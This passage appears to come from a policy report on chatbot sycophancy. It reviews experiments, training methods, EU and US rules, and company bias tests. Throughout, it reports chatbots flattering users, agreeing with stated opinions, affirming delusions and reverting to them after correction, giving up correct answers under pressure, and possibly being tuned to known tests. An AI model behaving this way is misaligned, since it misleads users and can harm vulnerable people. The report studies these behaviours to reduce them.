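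These experiments show that an interface can change what people open, but this may not change what they believe. In a separate study of search on debated topics, Rieger, Kulane and colleagues found that the search system affected how people interacted with the results but not how much their attitudes changed. Suzuki and Yamamoto's results in Japan fit this pattern.

Alerts about biased rankings did affect opinions, though the people studied were undecided voters. In 2017, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues reported three experiments with 3,600 people. A slanted ranking shifted voting preferences by 39% without an alert, 22% with a simple alert and 14% with a more detailed one. These are relative increases in support, so the changes in percentage points are smaller. Only alternating the results between candidates removed the effect. Even people who were warned about the slant were partly swayed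 by it, which is a reason for the company to fix the ranking, if it can, instead of warning people about it.

### Changing how the chatbot replies

Designers can change how a chatbot handles a user's opinion, for example by turning it into a question, even though there is no list of links to rearrange. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues tested this method at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then rewrote each one as a statement, a belief ("I believe...") or a conviction ("I am convinced..."). Two language models graded replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy.

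Chatbots showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question. Their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher when the user put the same claims in other forms, and they agreed most when the user sounded most certain. They were also more sycophantic when the message said "I believe" than when it said "the user believes".

Dubois and colleagues then had the chatbots convert statements into questions before answering. This reduced sycophancy much more than telling them not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model rewrote the message and passed only the question to the chatbot, perhaps because this hid how strongly the user felt. Users could get some of this benefit themselves by asking "Is nuclear power safe?" instead of stating that it is.

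The rewritten question also needs to be neutral, because a question can still presume an answer, as Stafford's questions about Sheffield did. If the chatbot has stored the user's political views from earlier conversations, rewording the latest message won't remove them. AISI tested single, artificial messages on matters without a clear correct answer, and measured only the replies, not their effect on anyone's beliefs.

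Instructions can also have large effects. In a Georgia Tech simulation reported in October 2026, a single instruction reduced replies affirming delusions by 73.8%. The simulation can't show how real users would respond.

The timing of an instruction may matter. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tried several corrections, such as telling the chatbot to be honest at the fourth turn, partway through conversations with simulated deluded users. Each correction made the chatbot challenge the delusion, but once the user resumed the original argument, it returned to affirming the delusion within a few turns. The chatbot criticised the claims correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation, so it had the relevant knowledge.

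Luthra suspects that the chatbot was following its own earlier replies. The tests were small and mostly used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, but logs from real people with delusions fit this explanation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* analysed more than 390,000 messages between 19 people and their chatbots, and found that the chatbot's influence on itself did the most to sustain a delusion. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. If Luthra is right, one honest reply in a long, agreeable conversation may do little good, and starting a new conversation might work better, though neither study tested that.

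### Chatbots that argue back

A chatbot could also challenge its users. The questioning chatbot that Rathje and colleagues tested made people's views slightly less extreme, but users thought it was biased. In *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) doubt that chatbots make good challengers in a group discussion. A chatbot has no goals or social stake in the outcome, so its objections can feel artificial, and people may defer to it instead of examining its arguments.

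De Jong and colleagues propose using a chatbot to prepare for an argument with other people. Each person comes up with ideas alone, then the chatbot helps express them clearly and raises the objections that others are likely to make. This approach deliberately keeps some confirmation bias, on the theory that people are good at finding arguments for their own side and at spotting flaws in other people's. A group can benefit from one-sided members if they disagree and share an interest in the truth. The researchers haven't tested the proposal, and someone who rehearsed with the chatbot but never met the group might simply become better at defending their original view.

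Another option is to have several simulated characters debate the question, so that no single voice opposes the user. Li Shi and colleagues compared such a system with ordinary search in *Argumentative Experience* (2024) and reported that it reduced confirmation bias and people's conviction in their initial beliefs. The same people used both systems, so using one may have affected how they used the other. Still, the study offers more direct evidence than most sycophancy research that dialogue could improve on search.

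### Training against sycophancy

Unlike instructions, training changes the underlying model, so it might make an assistant less agreeable in every conversation. An early attempt, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), found that Google's PaLM models would agree with incorrect sums if the user did, even when they could otherwise tell that the sums were wrong. The researchers trained the models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. This reduced the problem, especially when they left out claims that the model couldn't already judge correctly. OpenAI has since used a training reward aimed at reducing sycophancy, according to a document cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026).

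It is hard to teach a model to resist pressure without also making it reject good arguments and correct opinions. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model agree less by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote. The adjustment also reduced the model's agreement with correct facts, from 100% to 70% when the user spoke neutrally, but by only 3% when the user spoke like a friend.

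The user's neutral tone had already removed most of the sycophancy before any adjustment. On the topics where the model tended to be sycophantic, it agreed with a friendly user 93% of the time and with a neutral one 5% of the time. Changing the tone therefore achieved the researchers' goal for the adjustment without making the model reject facts. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises the related concern that a model trained not to give in may also become worse at changing its answer for good reasons.

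Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, address this by rewarding a model separately for resisting social pressure and for following the evidence it is given. Their training also rewards consistency, factual accuracy and not agreeing for its own sake. Across five models, it reduced sycophancy on all their measures. It also reduced one kind they hadn't trained against, in which the user suggests an answer in advance, by up to 17 points. Teaching both abilities seems a better goal than reducing agreement in general. But as with the other training methods, the researchers tested only models, so the effect on users' beliefs is unknown.

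### From search engines to chatbots

The evidence for giving people several perspectives carries over best from search to chat. Leung and Urminsky tested this with both, and average beliefs shifted by about the same amount. The evidence for rewording questions carries over only partly, because Bing's rewording seems to have changed what searchers believed, while AISI's changed only what chatbots wrote.

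Asking chatbot users to consider the opposite question first should be easy to test, since a chatbot could ask before it answers, but the case for doing so rests on analogy. Hiding or labelling agreeable results would be harder in a chatbot, because one answer may mix agreeable and disagreeable points. A company could put a general warning about sycophancy above every answer, but the search labels worked because they applied to particular results. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a general warning about political bias made people less willing to accept corrections that economists would support. A warning about sycophancy might likewise make people discount good information along with the flattery.

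### False balance

Presenting both sides can mislead people when the evidence mostly supports one. In the earlier example of the supplement that didn't prevent colds, 30% of reports were favourable. If a chatbot always showed equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reports, they would cancel out, and a user who was 60% sure the supplement worked would stay at 60%. An unbiased source would have lowered her belief to about 22%. A user who started at 40% would also stay there, instead of falling to 11%. Forced balance wouldn't widen the gap between their beliefs, but it would stop both users from learning that the supplement doesn't work.

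Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that where misinformation is common, as it was about Barack Obama's birthplace, broader results could expose some users to more of it while diluting it for others. Someone who searches for evidence that he was born in Kenya would benefit from seeing more reliable pages, but someone who asks where he was born needs only the answer. Broadening therefore makes most sense when a question is one-sided and open to real dispute. On settled questions, a chatbot can mention that some people disagree and explain why the evidence is against them, without giving both sides equal space.

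Giving views space in proportion to the evidence requires someone to decide which questions are settled, and the decision will sometimes be wrong or look partisan. But a fixed rule of equal space is also a judgement about the evidence, and often a worse one.

### Consent and competition

Changing what people see for their own good is paternalistic, especially if they don't know about it. *Searching for the Whole Truth* (2023) warns that making some results harder to reach can reduce people's autonomy, feel like censorship and lead them to explore less. People may also not notice when the system hides the wrong thing, as happened when Rieger and colleagues hid random results.

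Rieger and colleagues (2021) recommend hiding results only with the user's consent, explaining why each one is hidden, and making the feature easy to correct or turn off. They also point out that a search engine would need to know people's opinions to identify agreeable results, and that collecting political beliefs could conflict with European privacy law. They suggest using only behaviour from the current session, such as several clicks in a row on results that favour the same side. A chatbot could similarly rely only on opinions the user has stated in the current conversation.

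An optional tool would avoid some of these objections. When Leung and Urminsky asked 101 people about a "Search Broadly" button, 84% said they were interested in using one. But expressing interest is much easier than using the button, and the people most attached to their beliefs may be the least likely to use it. Making broader answers the default and letting people turn them off would reach more users.

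Companies may worry that users will leave for a more agreeable rival, since participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Naveed and Fain gave better ratings to chatbots that disagreed with them less. Participants didn't rate Leung and Urminsky's broad chatbot lower, probably because it answered a question from several perspectives and didn't contradict an opinion the user had just stated. If that explanation is right, companies could broaden answers at little commercial risk, but telling users they are wrong would be riskier. Researchers could test this by giving people a broad chatbot for a few weeks, letting them switch to an agreeable one at any time, and counting how many do.

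## Which laws and company policies does the evidence support?

When lawmakers wrote the rules that now cover chatbots, they were mostly worried about illegal content, suicide, child safety, elections and political slant. None of the measures in the table prohibits a chatbot from making users more confident in what they already believe, but some could limit sycophancy or help researchers measure its effects.

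| Measure | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, duties for very large services | Risk assessment, yearly audits, data for researchers | Applies to Google Search; ChatGPT has until January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | No manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | In force since February 2025 |
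| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign assess their most advanced models for "harmful manipulation" | Voluntary, available since July 2025 |
| US state attorneys general's letter | Sixteen safeguards against sycophantic and delusional answers | A request, backed by existing state laws |
| California's SB 243 | Disclosure that a companion chatbot is AI, and a plan for suicidal users | In force since January 2026 |
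| US federal purchasing rules | Truthful and politically neutral models | In force, for government purchases only |

The direct comparisons showed no sign that chatbots entrench beliefs more than search does, but most were too small to detect a modest effect. This evidence is a weak basis for restricting what chatbots tell people. It better supports requiring companies to measure whether their chatbots entrench beliefs and to disclose the results.

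### The European Union

The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to get this status, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). Google Search already had it, so researchers can use the Act to study Google's AI Overviews. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using the Act to find out whether Overviews take readers away from news sites.

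The Digital Services Act will require OpenAI to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists harm to elections, fundamental rights and mental well-being among these risks. It doesn't list entrenchment of beliefs, but the Act also covers civic discourse, which might include it. Two findings would justify checking for entrenchment. Opposite search queries pushed people's beliefs apart in Leung and Urminsky's experiments, and a third of Google's AI Overviews on debate questions opened with a yes or a no. For a useful risk assessment, OpenAI would ask ChatGPT each disputed question from both sides and compare the answers.

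It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. It is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search feature, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the part that retrieves information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less sure, because the decision doesn't seem to separate the two. They think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. This matters because a chatbot can agree with a user, or give in after repeated objections, without searching.

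Another duty that could matter here is to offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't rely on profiling (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). For a chatbot, this might mean an option to answer without stored memories. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made three of four models less likely to tell students that they had done something wrong, which supports offering the option. But the option would do nothing about opinions the user states in the current conversation.

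The AI Act's ban on manipulation fits sycophancy badly. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that agrees with users because of its training may not use any such technique, and a firmer opinion about nuclear power is hardly significant harm. The ban fits covert persuasion better, but in the trial by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a basic income by about one percentage point.

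The code of practice treats harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks from the most advanced models, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This risk covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, especially over several turns of conversation. Experiments on persuasion support including it. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly half of the people who opposed an AI system's position ended up supporting it. Sycophancy is a different problem because a sycophantic chatbot isn't promoting a fixed position. A company could therefore follow the code closely without testing whether its model reinforces what users already think.

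### The United States

The main American document on sycophancy is a letter that state attorneys general (2025) sent to 13 companies on 9 December 2025. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), 42 attorneys general supported it. They defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, and warned that allowing it may break existing laws on defective products and deceptive practices. They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to sixteen changes.

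The letter relies mostly on deaths, delusions and harm to children, so it isn't evidence about ordinary political beliefs. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues and the logs of delusional users do support its concern that a small number of people can come to serious harm. But some of its requests have more support than others:

- Testing for sycophancy before release, and publishing the results, has the clearest justification. OpenAI had no such test in its release process when it shipped the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.
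- Training the people who rate answers also makes sense, since the preference for agreement differed greatly between the groups of raters that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied. It wouldn't affect the thumbs-up data that ordinary users provide.
- A permanent on-screen warning has much weaker support, because a general warning can also make people less willing to accept accurate corrections, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found.

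State officials have since moved from letters to a lawsuit and a subpoena. Kentucky sued Character.AI in 2026, the first state action against an AI chatbot according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. It covers sycophancy, advertising, user engagement and health data, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively", ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reports. The investigation could produce internal test results that no outside researcher has seen, but prosecutors don't have to publish what they collect.

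California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs. Operators must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. These rules may be worthwhile for other reasons, but little evidence suggests they would reduce entrenchment. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, advice influenced people just as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a person.

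The July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is the only one of these measures about political balance. It applies to models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is the official guidance on the order's two principles, which are that models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and that they must be neutral, nonpartisan tools. Agencies can ask companies for bias tests, including tests with pairs of political prompts. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

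The neutrality principle bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless those are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A chatbot that pushed every user to the left would break this rule, but one that gave liberals liberal answers and conservatives conservative ones might not, because the users' own messages prompted the slant. The truthfulness principle is closer to what the evidence supports, since chatbots under pressure often abandoned correct answers.

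Agencies have not settled on one wording. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that formal rulemaking will follow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version drops the ban on partisan judgements and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factually. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". A day later, the Pentagon told its buyers that both of the original principles were mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

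### What companies promise and what they test

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a rule against sycophancy. The factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user words an objective question, and the model should not change its position just to agree with the user. On topics with several serious views, the model should describe them fairly and give more attention to those with better support. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude also rejects flattery. It asks for balanced information on contested questions, but not for false balance where the evidence is clear.

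These standards are sensible and avoid the main problem with giving every side equal space, but models don't reliably meet them. All 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave more points for the user's side than against it. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, models from both companies adopted false premises after enough argument.

Both companies also publish tests of political balance. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an automated test. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists the five faults the test scores, including unbalanced coverage and "user escalation", where the model mirrors or amplifies the user's stance. OpenAI found that its models were close to objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, and that GPT-5 scored 30% lower for bias than earlier models.

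OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, though. If politics came up as often as in the Claude conversations that Velez and colleagues cite (5.75%), up to

0.01 / 5.75 ≈ 0.17%

of political responses could be biased, or about one in 575. That is still low, but it is an average. Someone looking for confirmation may be more likely to write the kind of charged prompt on which the model did worse.

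Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach a topic from opposite sides. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, then that it weakens it. A model is even-handed if it puts equal effort into both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above GPT-5 and Llama 4 and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, according to *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*. All of these are older models, but Anthropic's documentation for a 2026 model still had a section on even-handedness.

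A chatbot could get a perfect score for even-handedness and still entrench every user's views. For example, it could write equally strong cases for and against a law but show supporters only the case for it and opponents only the case against it. Anthropic separately scores whether answers acknowledge opposing arguments, which is more relevant, though brief caveats may not offset a one-sided answer.

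To test for sycophancy, a company should keep the question the same and change only what the user seems to believe. Conlon and Schwardmann did this with their pairs of opening messages. Neither company's political test makes quite this comparison, although OpenAI's score for user escalation comes close.

### Publishing sycophancy measurements

The evidence best supports requiring companies to publish sycophancy measurements. Models rank differently from one test to another, so users learn little from a single good score. A company could report how its model's answers change with the user's stated view, how often the model abandons correct answers under repeated argument, and how both change when memory is on. It should also report how often the model accepts good corrections, because otherwise it could improve its score by making the model reject them.

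Georgetown Law (2025) argues that disclosure needs consistent criteria and measurements over time, so the public can tell whether harm is falling. Outsiders can already run many tests, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, but only the company can test a model before release, when the results could still change the decision to ship it.

The choice of grader can affect the scores. When Anthropic had GPT-5 re-grade 250 prompts from its even-handedness test, GPT-5 differed most from the original grader on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair as even-handed even when one answer was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. Companies might also train models to do well on a known test, so outside auditors should keep some of the questions secret. Under the Digital Services Act, companies choose their own auditors, which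 makes independent checks more important.

Nobody has shown that publishing scores would change what users believe. The argument for publishing them is that it costs little, doesn't restrict what assistants can say, and would provide evidence on whether stronger measures are needed.

### Letting researchers see conversations

Researchers could audit Google because they could see what it showed people. Robertson and colleagues needed only a browser extension and a few hundred volunteers. Anyone can also type a query and save the results page. A chatbot's answer may depend on months of earlier conversation that only the user and the company can see. Outsiders can test a chatbot with invented users, but they can't tell how closely those users resemble real ones.

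The Digital Services Act will only partly help. Vetted researchers will be able to ask OpenAI for data on systemic risks. Other researchers will have a right only to publicly accessible data, which excludes private conversations.

Researchers can study common behaviour by asking users to donate their conversations, but to study rare harm they need access to conversations on a scale that only companies have. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in about one Claude conversation in 2,100. At that rate, 10,000 donated conversations would contain about five such cases, and people with delusions may be less willing to donate.

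Conversations with chatbots can be far more revealing than search results, so companies shouldn't just hand them over to researchers. Researchers could instead send their analysis to the company and receive only totals, and someone independent could check that the analysis ran properly. They would also need to link conversations from the same person, with that person's consent, to see whether a belief gets stronger over several chats.

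Researchers couldn't tell from even complete logs whether a chatbot changed anyone's mind. They would also need surveys and random assignment, and a right to data wouldn't let them run experiments. The Facebook study by Nyhan and colleagues, in which Meta took part but couldn't block publication, is a better model. A similar agreement with a chatbot company could let researchers test the effects of memory and sycophancy on real users over several months.

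### Broad answers and user education

The evidence doesn't support a law requiring broad answers by default, because researchers haven't shown that such answers make beliefs more accurate or bring opponents closer together. Companies have good reason to try broad answers, especially when users ask one-sided questions about disputed topics, and to publish the results.

User education is useful partly because it doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as balance. General advice to be sceptical looks unpromising, and in experiments by Aslett and colleagues, advice to search online made people more likely to believe false news. Teaching specific habits seems better. For example, schools could teach people to phrase their beliefs as questions when they use a chatbot, since questions drew almost no sycophancy in AISI's tests. Nobody has tested whether such lessons change how people use chatbots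 or what they come to believe, and people who want confirmation may ignore them.

### Free speech and official balance

A rule about how a chatbot must answer political questions would probably face a free-speech challenge in the United States. Challengers would argue that the government was telling a private company what to say on disputed subjects and restricting what users can ask to read. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a social media company's choices about what to include in its feeds. Courts have not settled whether it also protects a chatbot's answers. In an early ruling in 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech.

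Requiring a company to publish test results leaves it free to answer as it likes, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. In 2024, for example, an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and extremism. A requirement to report how often a model abandons a correct answer should be easier to defend, because the company would be reporting a fact about its product, not an opinion on a political category. The government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, so the federal purchasing rules have a firmer legal basis than similar rules for everyone would have.

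The objection to officials defining balance is stronger, and the executive order illustrates it. The order bans manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), so a rule meant to require neutrality labels one side's ideas as dogma. Another administration could label different ideas that way. A company that wants government contracts may adjust its model to please whoever is in office. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicised its even-handedness as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

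Leaving the decision to companies doesn't make it neutral either, since a few firms would set the balance for hundreds of millions of people. Researchers described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business propose asking users instead. Users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some popular models, and a small change to the prompt produced answers that more of them trusted. But users are poor judges of a slant in their own favour. If each person rated only their own conversations, the most sycophantic chatbot could look the most neutral, so people with opposing views would have to rate the same answers.

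Regulators can test a chatbot's consistency without deciding which political side is right. They can give it the same question from a user who sounds liberal and one who sounds conservative, and check whether the facts and arguments change. A model with a fixed slant would pass, so regulators would also need questions with known answers, and they should leave disputes over values out of the test.
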